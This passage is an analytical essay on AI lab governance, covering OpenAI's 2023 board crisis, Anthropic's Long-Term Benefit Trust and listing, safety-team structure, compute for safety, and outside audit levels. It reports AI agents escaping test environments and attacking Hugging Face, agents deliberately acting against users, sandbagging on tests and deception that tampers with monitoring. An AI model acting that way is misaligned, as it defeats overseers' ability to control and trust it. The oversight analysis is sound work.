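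The directors gathered evidence before they acted. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who sat on the board, assembled seventy pages of internal messages to show why Altman should not run the company. According to an investigation by *The New Yorker*, recounted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, he sent them as disappearing messages because he feared Altman. This may have protected Sutskever, but it left the board with less evidence to show others. Meanwhile Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house and, by his own account, spent more than twelve hours a day on calls.

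These inputs failed together, as Larkfield's would in a conflict. Each employee who sided with Altman made the board's plan look less likely to work, which gave other employees and investors a reason to side with him too, and even Sutskever joined the call for his return.

### A weak structure or a badly prepared board?

Many people who sympathised with the directors thought they had handled the dismissal badly. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* argues that the directors had time to consult lawyers and write a clear statement, since they had talked for weeks without a leak. It says the board could have asked the several executives who had complained about Altman to do so on the record, and should have expected him to fight back, or at least to recruit for a new venture. It concludes that the board instead went in with "basically no explanation, no plan".

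The criticism is largely fair. Of the things the board lacked, an explanation was the only one it could have supplied itself, and its silence let others tell the staff what was at stake. Toner said the following month that the dismissal was about trust in Altman and not AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI," says Helen Toner*. By then, many people had assumed that the board was trying to slow the company down.

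She also had to explain her remark that OpenAI's collapse could be "consistent with the mission", which she had made in reply to a company lawyer who, she said, was trying to intimidate her. The remark is defensible as a description of a charity's duties, since one meant to benefit humanity might have to close a business that endangered people. But it was unlikely to reassure employees who were about to lose their jobs and equity.

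Poor preparation does not fully explain the outcome, though. If the board had published Sutskever's evidence on the first afternoon, some employees would probably have waited to hear more, and Microsoft might have accepted an orderly change of leader. But Microsoft would still have had the money and the computers, and staff would still have had equity to protect. The structure also gave the directors a reason for secrecy, because preparing more thoroughly would have meant involving more people who worked for Altman, any of whom could have warned him. A board with its own lawyers and investigators would have faced less of this problem.

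Outsiders still cannot easily judge whether the evidence justified the dismissal. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the board had not needed to dismiss Altman. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had neither explained how the firm reached this view nor shared the firm's report inside or outside the company.

Toner said in November 2026 that she would "of course" vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. She was speaking on *Decoder*, a podcast by The Verge, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She argued that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and she wanted different structures that involve more people. OpenAI's nonprofit board was already supposed to be such a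 structure. It gave several people authority over the chief executive, but he kept most of the relationships they needed to use that authority.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

TIME reports that during the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. His answer was meant to reassure them, but it also implies a limit on Anthropic's safeguard, because a trust that cannot do what OpenAI's board did also cannot remove a chief executive who deserves to be removed.

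Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, after a round of fundraising. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the number of these directors was to rise gradually, based on the passage of time and the amount of money Anthropic raised.

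In December 2023 the trustees chose one of Anthropic's five directors and expected eventually to choose three. A company spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that even then the Trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. That is accurate, but the directors it elects could vote to dismiss the chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat of OpenAI's crisis at the company.

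The Trust's current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a more recent trustee, has a background in law, governance and international affairs, according to Anthropic. Paul Christiano, an early trustee, now sits on OpenAI's committee. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complains that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

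That complaint matters less for choosing directors than it would for approving models, because a trustee with no technical training can recognise an honest and capable candidate. It matters more for removing directors, because trustees can't notice that a director has accepted a bad safety argument if they would have accepted it themselves. In 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as a director. Anthropic emphasised his experience of developing more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. He is used to proving that a product is safe before selling it, though the evidence for a drug is quite different from the evidence for an AI model.

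Trustees also need to know what is happening inside the company. Under the original design, Anthropic must notify them before certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. They also advise the board and leadership on AI's benefits and risks. But a failed safety test might not count as a significant change, and managers decide what an adviser sees unless a contract provides otherwise. If the trustees had to rely on those managers for evidence and lawyers, they would be in much the same position as OpenAI's directors in 2023.

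### What the prospectus says about control

Anthropic's prospectus for a stock market listing, planned for November 2026, sets out a board of seven. The Trust elects three directors. Other shareholders elect another three, and Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

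The prospectus can describe the Trust as electing a majority of the board because it counts the seventh director as one of the Trust's. In a dispute, the Trust may not have that majority. If the board decides by simple majority, dismissing the chief executive takes four votes. The trustees can be sure of at most three, since they can replace any of those directors who disagrees with them. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trustees need the founders' consent to choose a replacement. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says more cautiously in the Boston 25 News article that the trustees may be unable to remove a majority of the directors.

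Because the Trust formally elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which need not have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using that exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Amodei is a founder and the chief executive's sister, and the committee limits the Trust's control of the board in practice.

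The founders vote through Founder LLC, whose single share always carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, even if Anthropic issues more shares to the public. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast those votes (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*), so four founders who agreed with the trustees could help them change the board. The Trust has its best chance of acting against a chief executive when the other founders have also lost faith in him.

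Shareholders can also change the Trust itself. The 2023 design let a large enough supermajority alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow as the Trust gained power. Anthropic defended this override as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. The prospectus adds a class of shares that gives employees votes on special matters, and thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares staff have pledged to charity, so these voters may care more about the mission than the average investor does, but they also work under the founders.

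A serious argument for giving the founders this much power is that they can outvote outside investors, who are the most likely source of pressure to release models early. The founders left OpenAI over safety and have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. Trustees may also make mistakes, and a trust that nobody could overrule would depend as much on a few people's judgement as the company it was meant to restrain. The argument's weakness is that the founders' power protects Anthropic from outside investors, while the Trust is most needed if the founders themselves are wrong.

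Financial independence also covers only the trustees, since the company's directors may own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, holds 9,410 shares, and that a charitable fund he set up has expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. He could not take the fund's money back, but if it bought the shares, a fall in their price would leave less for the causes he chose.

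When most of the founders have gone, their special share will disappear, and thezvi expects the Trust to run the company. The board will also divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the directors quickly. These changes would strengthen the Trust only in the long run, and thezvi suspects they will come after the period in which Anthropic expects AI to become most powerful.

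### The week after a dismissal

OpenAI's board could dismiss its chief executive in an afternoon, but could not keep the company working for a week afterwards. Anthropic's trustees would find it harder to dismiss theirs. If they concluded that Dario Amodei had hidden a dangerous test result, they would need the seventh director's vote to dismiss him, and they would have to act before the founders and employees could organise to overrule them.

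If the trustees got that far, money would be a smaller problem than it was at OpenAI. Anthropic had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, by thezvi's account, so it could pay its staff even if no investor gave it more. Its access to computing power also looks safer. Anthropic has promised to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, and its suppliers would have little reason to cut off a customer that was still paying. Those that own shares, including Google and Amazon, hold at least some without ordinary voting rights.

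The same contracts would endanger Anthropic if the staff left, because it would still owe the money and would need people who can build and sell models to earn it. The founders include the chief science officer, the chief architect, the chief compute officer and the head of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. If they resigned together, a new chief executive would have plenty of cash and computers but might not have anyone who knew how to train the next model safely. Rival developers would gladly hire the founders and many of the 5,300 other employees.

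A united group of founders could therefore probably defeat the trustees, even without using their votes. The trustees would have a much better chance if several founders supported them, or if the trustees replaced one of their own directors over a narrower issue that gave employees no reason to leave. OpenAI's nonprofit is in a somewhat better position than in 2023, since it can now block a model without dismissing anyone. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general's power over the nonprofit's directors should also cover a failure to remove company directors who undermine the mission.

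Anthropic's trustees could prepare for a crisis with little effort. They could retain their own lawyers, agree with the board on a possible successor and decide what they would tell staff on the first day. They could also use their appointment power to obtain something closer to an approval right. The board already has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If four directors voted to require that committee's consent for every major release, the committee could later stop a dangerous model without putting the whole company at risk. The trustees would be most likely to win the fourth vote before there was a particular model to argue about.

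## Safety teams inside the company

Directors, trustees and committee members mostly judge evidence that employees have produced. If the safety committee of Anthropic's board wanted to know whether a new model could break into a hospital's network, someone on the staff would have to run the test, and someone else would decide how much time and computing power to give it. Developers disagree about whether such people should work among the researchers who train the models or in a team with its own head, and OpenAI has tried both arrangements.

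### The case for integration

People who favour integration point out that a model's behaviour comes largely from its training, so changing the behaviour requires changing the training. Suppose Larkfield's researchers find a method that makes a model cheaper to run but stops it from writing out its reasoning in words people can read. A separate safety department that receives the finished model can only report that its monitoring software no longer works. A safety researcher on the team that invented the method could have asked for a version that kept the reasoning readable.

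The pace of development strengthens the argument for keeping safety teams inside the company. In a July 2026 staff memo, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that the company was "training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly, according to AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. A department that needs a month to understand each model may not finish before the researchers move on to the next one. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had moved safety work "deeper into the model lifecycle" and raised its standards for evidence that models behave as intended.

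A separate department can also become a checkpoint that everyone else tries to get past. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author defended OpenAI's 2024 decision to break up one of its safety teams, cites the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Safety teams had warned about the faults that destroyed both shuttles, and managers ignored the warnings. The author concludes that a company should build safety into every part of its work, and thinks this "whole of company" approach probably explains why Anthropic's research is so good.

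Each step of this argument is open to challenge. Changing the training may make a model safer, but it doesn't reveal what the model can do or whether the company should release it. People who have spent months correcting a model's faults tend to believe they have succeeded, so they may be the wrong people to judge the result. Their knowledge is valuable, but a company could also get it by moving experienced trainers into a separate evaluation team for a year or two. The company would need to keep replacing them, since their knowledge would soon go out of date.

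The shuttle disasters are weaker evidence for integration than they appear to be. One reader of Hyperdimensional replied that they show the danger of ignoring a safety team rather than the advantage of not having one. That seems right, because NASA's managers could overrule the people who raised concerns. An approval right would have addressed that problem more directly than integration.

The author answered that he wanted safety staff throughout the company and was not arguing against employing them. Another reader pointed out that a company can make safety part of everyone's job and still keep a research team with its own charter, and that such a team might discover something that engineers busy with their own projects would miss. This is hard to dispute. If safety is only part of everyone's job, each engineer may also assume that a colleague has checked the thing that worries them.

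### The case for separation

The opposing argument is that a research chief at a commercial developer has to produce better models quickly, and a test that delays a model makes that harder. If the chief also supervises the evaluators, the same person can decide how much testing is enough and has to answer for the delay. Caputo writes that, inside AI laboratories, work meant to benefit everyone and work meant to earn a profit have diverging aims.

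A release deadline can affect the outcome of safety testing even if everyone is honest. Suppose Larkfield's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 20% of a set of simulated break-ins. A new model completes 3 of its first 20 attempts, or 15%. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, and running another 200 to narrow that range would take two weeks. A research chief who has promised the model by Friday can correctly point out that 15% is below 20% and call the testing finished. The people who decide on the release then don't know whether the model's true success rate is above the 20% threshold.

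A company could add safety to the research chief's targets. A sensible chief already has some reason to care, since a model that escapes from its test environment embarrasses the research team as well as the safety team. But safety is a less visible target than speed, because everyone at Larkfield will notice if the model is two weeks late and no one will notice that extra testing prevented an accident.

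Staff may also resist pressure from their managers. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after putting its safety teams under a research leader, though a disputed release in a quieter year would test that arrangement more fairly.

The greatest difficulty for separation is that all reporting lines inside a company eventually meet. A safety chief who reports to the chief executive instead of the research chief still answers to someone with commercial targets. The case for separation is therefore a much stronger reason to have the safety chief report to the board than to create another department. Separation can also limit what evaluators learn, because researchers who see them as outsiders may stop mentioning small oddities in casual conversation.

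The argument for integration is most convincing for research that changes how a model behaves, while the argument for separation is most convincing for judging whether the model is dangerous. A developer could therefore put alignment researchers (who try to make models act as intended) with the people who train models, and keep the people who evaluate its dangers in a separate unit. Companies often give both jobs to the same department. At OpenAI, Johannes Heidecke's work as head of safety systems covered both alignment and evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so any change in who his department reported to affected both.

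### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over those four years.

The promise was for a fixed amount of computing power, so its share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's capacity increased tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of it. The announcement also set no schedule, so managers could refuse a request in any month and still intend to keep the promise later.

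In May 2024, people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. He also complained more broadly about the company's priorities, as reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

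Most of this evidence comes from people who were unhappy with OpenAI. Hyperdimensional gives little weight to their criticism of its safety culture, because they had lost their jobs or resigned after losing an internal power struggle. That caution is reasonable for judgements of culture, which depend on the observer, but less persuasive for claims about computing power, because OpenAI keeps usage records and could publish how much the team received.

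Sutskever left at the same time as Leike, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company said it was integrating the work with its other research teams. Some of the function therefore moved to those teams, but it probably also shrank. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. He attributed the departures to people giving up individually, not to an organised purge. That group was broader than Superalignment, so the figures don't show exactly what happened to the team's own projects.

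The closure also meant that no team could claim the computing capacity OpenAI had promised. A researcher who joined another team could ask for machines to continue an experiment, but could no longer say that OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its 2023 capacity for the project. A promise of resources to a team ends when the team is closed, unless the company has specified what happens to those resources after a reorganisation.

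OpenAI's usual way of allocating computing power gives safety teams little protection either. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that executives often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas. Chen rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's computing power. The dispute was not specifically about safety, and foundational research could include much work that makes models more capable. But safety researchers who depend on credits must request computing power from executives who also need it for products.

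### What became of three later teams

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. Miles Brundage, who led the team, left in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's members to other teams. According to Fortune (2024), Brundage said that the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, would take over some of the work, but did not say where the other staff would go.

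OpenAI's economic research moved, but its advice on readiness probably ended as a distinct function, because the value of that advice depended on having people whose job was to tell the leadership that it was unprepared. Staff in other teams might still say so, but the company would no longer be paying them to do it. OpenAI publicly supported Brundage's plan to do independent policy research, which helps explain why he left but not why the company could not appoint another head.

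OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. The company described the team's purpose as ensuring that AI systems are safe, trustworthy and "consistently aligned with human values" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). When it disbanded the team, OpenAI gave the members other roles, made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", and attributed the change to routine reorganisation. Achiam resigned five months later.

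Gizmodo treats Mission Alignment as the apparent successor to Superalignment, but its closure evidently did not end alignment research at OpenAI. The same article mentions that Mia Glaese was the company's head of alignment in July 2026. OpenAI did lose a team responsible for the mission as a whole, and it is difficult to tell how much of the team's work its members took with them.

The Preparedness Team's function, by contrast, survived repeated changes of leadership. In 2025 its head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down to become an intern on a team working on health care. OpenAI said it had restructured its safety organisation and consolidated all governance under the Safety Advisory Group. Heidecke's job as head of safety systems later included preparedness evaluations. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted Astra because of preliminary evidence about its cybersecurity abilities.

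Someone at OpenAI was therefore still measuring hazards and telling managers about them in time for a response. It's less certain that the evaluators had as much influence as before, since their place in the company had changed. OpenAI still needed Preparedness's work for its release decisions but could do without AGI Readiness's advice, a difference that a count of closed teams would not show.

### Safety under a vice president of research

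On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one leader. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), Chen told staff in a memo that safety teams would report to Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke would leave, and Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems.

Glaese reports to Chen, so the research organisation now supervises both the people who build models and the people who look for their dangers. Chen attributed the change to growing demands on safety as the company trained and released models more quickly. That is a good argument for integrating alignment research, but for hazard evaluation, faster releases make it more important that someone can insist on slowing down.

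The change was more gradual than the headlines suggested. Stan notes that OpenAI had now moved safety under a research leader twice in less than two years. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* cites a report by The Information that safety was already under Chen by the spring of 2026. Glaese's appointment may therefore have added a level between the safety teams and Chen without changing who was ultimately in charge of them.

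The attack on Hugging Face began the day after Wired's report, so the merger could not have been a response to the attack. The merger is also a poor explanation for the attack. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized Chen's interview with MIT Technology Review, he said that this and other known escapes came from the same few models and the same flawed testing procedures in May and June, and that OpenAI had since dropped those procedures. He also acknowledged that the tests had taken place on his watch.

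If the report about the spring is accurate, Chen was then responsible for both the experiments and the staff who should have questioned them. People who favour separation can reasonably treat this as an example of the conflict they fear. But it doesn't show that a separate team would have prevented the attack, because a team outside research might not have known that the tests were running, let alone that nobody had switched on the monitors.

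OpenAI also lost experienced people around the time of the reorganisation. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. It also cites a Wired report that the alignment teams for OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganisation. People leave for many reasons, so these four departures don't prove that the new structure was to blame. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman attributes earlier exits to his "vibes" not fitting much of traditional AI safety work.

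OpenAI later introduced more formal checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. Reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of its test environments. The first review matters most because the Hugging Face attack came from models that nobody had proposed to release.

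OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. If the research organisation chooses which cases to refer, its leaders can settle doubtful ones themselves. The company could avoid this by automatically referring any case in which an evaluator disagrees with the decision to proceed. This would add little work in ordinary cases, and Glaese could still run both teams.

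### More computing power and staff after the attack

Chen also told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that OpenAI had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety. This percentage isn't directly comparable to the 20% OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023, because the totals are very different. If capacity had grown tenfold since then, 5% of it would equal half of OpenAI's 2023 capacity, or two and a half times what it promised Superalignment.

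The new resources may also go to live monitoring rather than research. In August OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing needed for whatever it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If it covered a quarter of the company's workload, it would add 5% to the total computing needed. That would improve live monitoring but give safety researchers no more machines for their own experiments. Judging the shift requires knowing how OpenAI divided the new resources between monitoring and research.

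Restricting one model also doesn't necessarily slow the company down. After OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Those figures imply that the total across these workloads fell by only about 2%. Because the expensive machines stay busy, managers can accept such a restriction more easily, but a team that can restrict one model has little control over how fast the company develops AI overall.

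On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would begin training its next model in January instead of November. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train models and run them for users. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.

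Anthropic announced a delay in training its latest AI model 11 days after its shares began trading, following an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. The timing suggests that the company could resist pressure from its new shareholders. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The founders' control of shareholder votes may have made the delay easier.

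These transfers also support integration, because they show how much safety work depends on the core business. Anthropic could quickly find more than 100 suitable people because they already worked on its core teams and knew how its models work. An outside organisation would have needed months to recruit that many, and some of them would have had to learn what Anthropic's staff already knew.

Leaders who can give safety teams resources at their own discretion can usually take them back the same way. OpenAI's leaders gave safety work more computing power when they were worried about agents escaping. In December 2025 they were worried about Google, and Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Current and former employees quoted by The Irish Times said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research into the models behind ChatGPT. If a competitor released a much better model, the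 same leaders would have to choose between catching up and guarding against escaping agents, and the safety teams' only claim to computing power would be the leaders' continued concern.

Anthropic has similar pressures. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February 2026 and wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* links this to the company's need to raise billions of dollars. Sharma's statement was general and did not describe anyone taking staff from his team. It is still relevant to how long the reassigned employees will stay, because their former managers will want them back when training resumes in January.

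Some of what such a grant produces will outlast it. If 100 engineers spend three months improving monitoring software and then return to their old teams, the company keeps the software, and the engineers may train the next model more carefully. Computing power is easier to lose, since managers can reassign machines in an afternoon and leave a long experiment unfinished. To make a grant more secure, a board could set a minimum share for safety, define what counts towards it, and require its approval for any reduction.

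### A protected unit inside the laboratory

Caputo proposes keeping the safety unit inside the developer, where it would retain its knowledge and access, but giving it some of the protections that American law has given to agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The president can dismiss the Federal Reserve's governors only for cause, which normally means serious misconduct or neglect of duty, and not over a disagreement about policy. The governors also serve staggered 14-year terms, so no president can quickly replace them all.

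OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacked such protections. Its membership also changed every year, so members had little time to learn from earlier decisions. The group could recommend doing nothing about a risk that the Preparedness Team had identified. Caputo wanted both groups to have a separate fund and a direct line to the board. He also wanted the board to ratify appointments to the groups and protect their members from dismissal.

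Suppose Larkfield creates a hazard panel of five people who serve five-year terms, with one term ending each year. A chief executive who wanted a friendlier panel could fill only one place a year and would need three vacancies to appoint a majority. If all five members rotated every year, the chief executive could replace the whole panel within 12 months. Unlike Larkfield's nonprofit, the panel would not have to negotiate access to each new model.

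The panel would still need a protected share of computing power if the research chief allocated time on Larkfield's machines. The board could give the panel a fixed quota and let it decide which tests to run first. Members would also need some protection after they left the panel. An evaluator who expects to return to the research department may not want to annoy its chief, whatever the rules on dismissal, and one who owns many Larkfield shares has another reason to hope for a release.

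Caputo accepts that such protections would slow decisions and use resources that could have gone into beneficial products. Long terms may suit central banking, which changes fairly slowly, but an evaluator who stopped training models five years ago might not recognise how a current model could hide its abilities. Shorter terms would keep members' knowledge current but make the panel somewhat less independent. Three years with no reappointment might be a reasonable compromise, since members could not win another term by pleasing anyone.

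The Supreme Court has also weakened the independence of American agencies. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it held that Congress could not protect the sole head of a consumer agency from dismissal by the president. The ruling concerned the Constitution and doesn't prevent a private company from limiting its chief executive's power. But part of the reasoning applies to companies too, because a protected official who is wrong is hard to correct. A panel that blocked safe models out of excessive caution could do real damage before its members' terms ended.

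The plan also depends on the board. If directors can rewrite the panel's charter, a chief executive could weaken the panel by persuading them to do so, without dismissing anyone. Caputo cites the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who doubts that unusual corporate structures will restrain the profit motive. Caputo agrees that an internal team needs someone above it with the power to resist the chief executive, and he thinks outside regulation would be necessary even if laboratories adopted his plan.

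### What rules and published policies require

Current rules cover some of this, but mostly in general terms. The European Commission published a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Signatories must say who in the company is responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking the most serious risks. Senior management must also ensure that these people have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.

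The resourcing commitment covers most of what a safety team needs, including the computing power that Superalignment lacked. Its weakness is the word "appropriate", because a team that received half the machines it requested would have to persuade a regulator that the company's decision was unreasonable. The company would know far more than the regulator about what else it was using the machines for.

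The code is more precise about reporting lines. Under it, regulators will presume an arrangement is sufficient if the senior manager who supports and monitors risk management is not also responsible for research or product development. Glaese leads both research and safety, so she would not meet that condition. OpenAI could give the role to someone else, or argue that a different arrangement meets the commitment equally well, so the merger alone doesn't put the company in breach.

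California's law SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues explain. This gives published promises some force. But developers may also avoid precise promises, such as a set budget for a safety team, because they could be fined for breaking them.

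The frameworks contain few such promises. Stelling and colleagues scored each company as a percentage on every criterion and recorded the relevant quotations and their reasons for each score, though they acknowledge that scoring required subjective judgement. Their weighted overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

Anthropic received 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer because it described a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each received 25% for mentioning a related role without much description. Most of the others received nothing, so the median was zero. A company that scored zero might still employ such an officer, but outsiders could not hold it to an arrangement it had never put in writing.

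A high score doesn't guarantee separation either. Anthropic calls its position the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in October 2024 it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a founder and its chief science officer. He presumably understood the models better than any outsider could, but he was also one of the people most responsible for building them.

Across the governance criteria, the median company scored 20%, while a company that matched the best competitor's commitment on each criterion would have scored 75%. This was the widest such gap in the study. It suggests that developers could improve their governance without waiting for new science. They already know how to appoint a risk officer or guarantee a budget, and some competitors have made similar written commitments.

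## Evaluators and auditors outside the company

The members of a protected panel inside Larkfield would still be Larkfield's employees. If evaluators employed by another organisation did the same work, no reorganisation at Larkfield could dissolve their team. But they would lose the logins, colleagues and overheard conversations that kept the panel well informed. How much this loss matters depends on the task, because some safety work requires only a customer account, while other work requires material that developers rarely show outsiders.

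### What a customer can find out

Anyone can pay to query a released model through its API, which is enough to learn whether it gives dangerous advice, whether a clever request defeats its filters, and whether its behaviour changes from month to month. Buying access also has an advantage over being invited to test. The developer may not know which accounts belong to testers, so it can't easily prepare a better-behaved version for them or shut them out.

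Testing a model before its release requires a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during or after training. To find out the worst a model could do, evaluators need a version without its safeguards. A model may do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Detecting this may require access to the model's written reasoning or internal workings.

Auditors need different evidence to answer questions about the company. To explain why a model misbehaves, investigators need records of its training. To find out whether managers follow their own written rules, auditors have to read records of past decisions and interview the people who made them. Unless they can see how the company uses its computers, they can't rule out that it has a more dangerous model it hasn't told them about.

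In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Some have had earlier access. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and the tests for GPT-5 included deception, cyberattacks and laboratory work.

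In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A customer could hardly have compiled that list, because the developers use these agents internally.

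### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with more than 40 others. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain business if audits became common. These co-authors also know better than most people what an audit would involve.

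They define an audit as a rigorous check by outsiders of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. Suppose Larkfield sells a well-guarded model and uses a more capable one internally with few safeguards. An auditor who examined only the product could correctly approve it and miss the greater danger. An audit limited to products on sale might well have missed the models that attacked Hugging Face.

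A finding can also go out of date when the company relaxes a filter or gives the same model a new tool. Combining parts that are each safe may create a danger. Good security around a public product achieves little if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly guarded research machine.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

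| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited assurance (AAL-1) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, its written reasoning, a switch for some filters, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate assurance (AAL-2) | Months at least | Part of the models' internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, interviews in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs |
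| High assurance (AAL-3) | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, relevant internal messages, authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| Very high assurance (AAL-4) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's machines, hardware checks, inspections at short notice by several teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

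With limited assurance, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. With moderate assurance, they rely mainly on what they have observed, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests, but they assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. High assurance should expose most concealment, and very high assurance should be reliable even if a well-funded company is determined to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues compare this last level to the verification of arms control treaties, and expect that governments would probably have to take part.

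This scale makes it hard for an outside auditor to be independent of the company, because the less the auditor trusts the company, the more cooperation it needs. An auditor who trusts the company can work from an API and some documents, but one who doesn't needs the weights, the training data and the right to make unannounced visits, all of which only the company can provide. The company may also have more reason to refuse an auditor who distrusts it.

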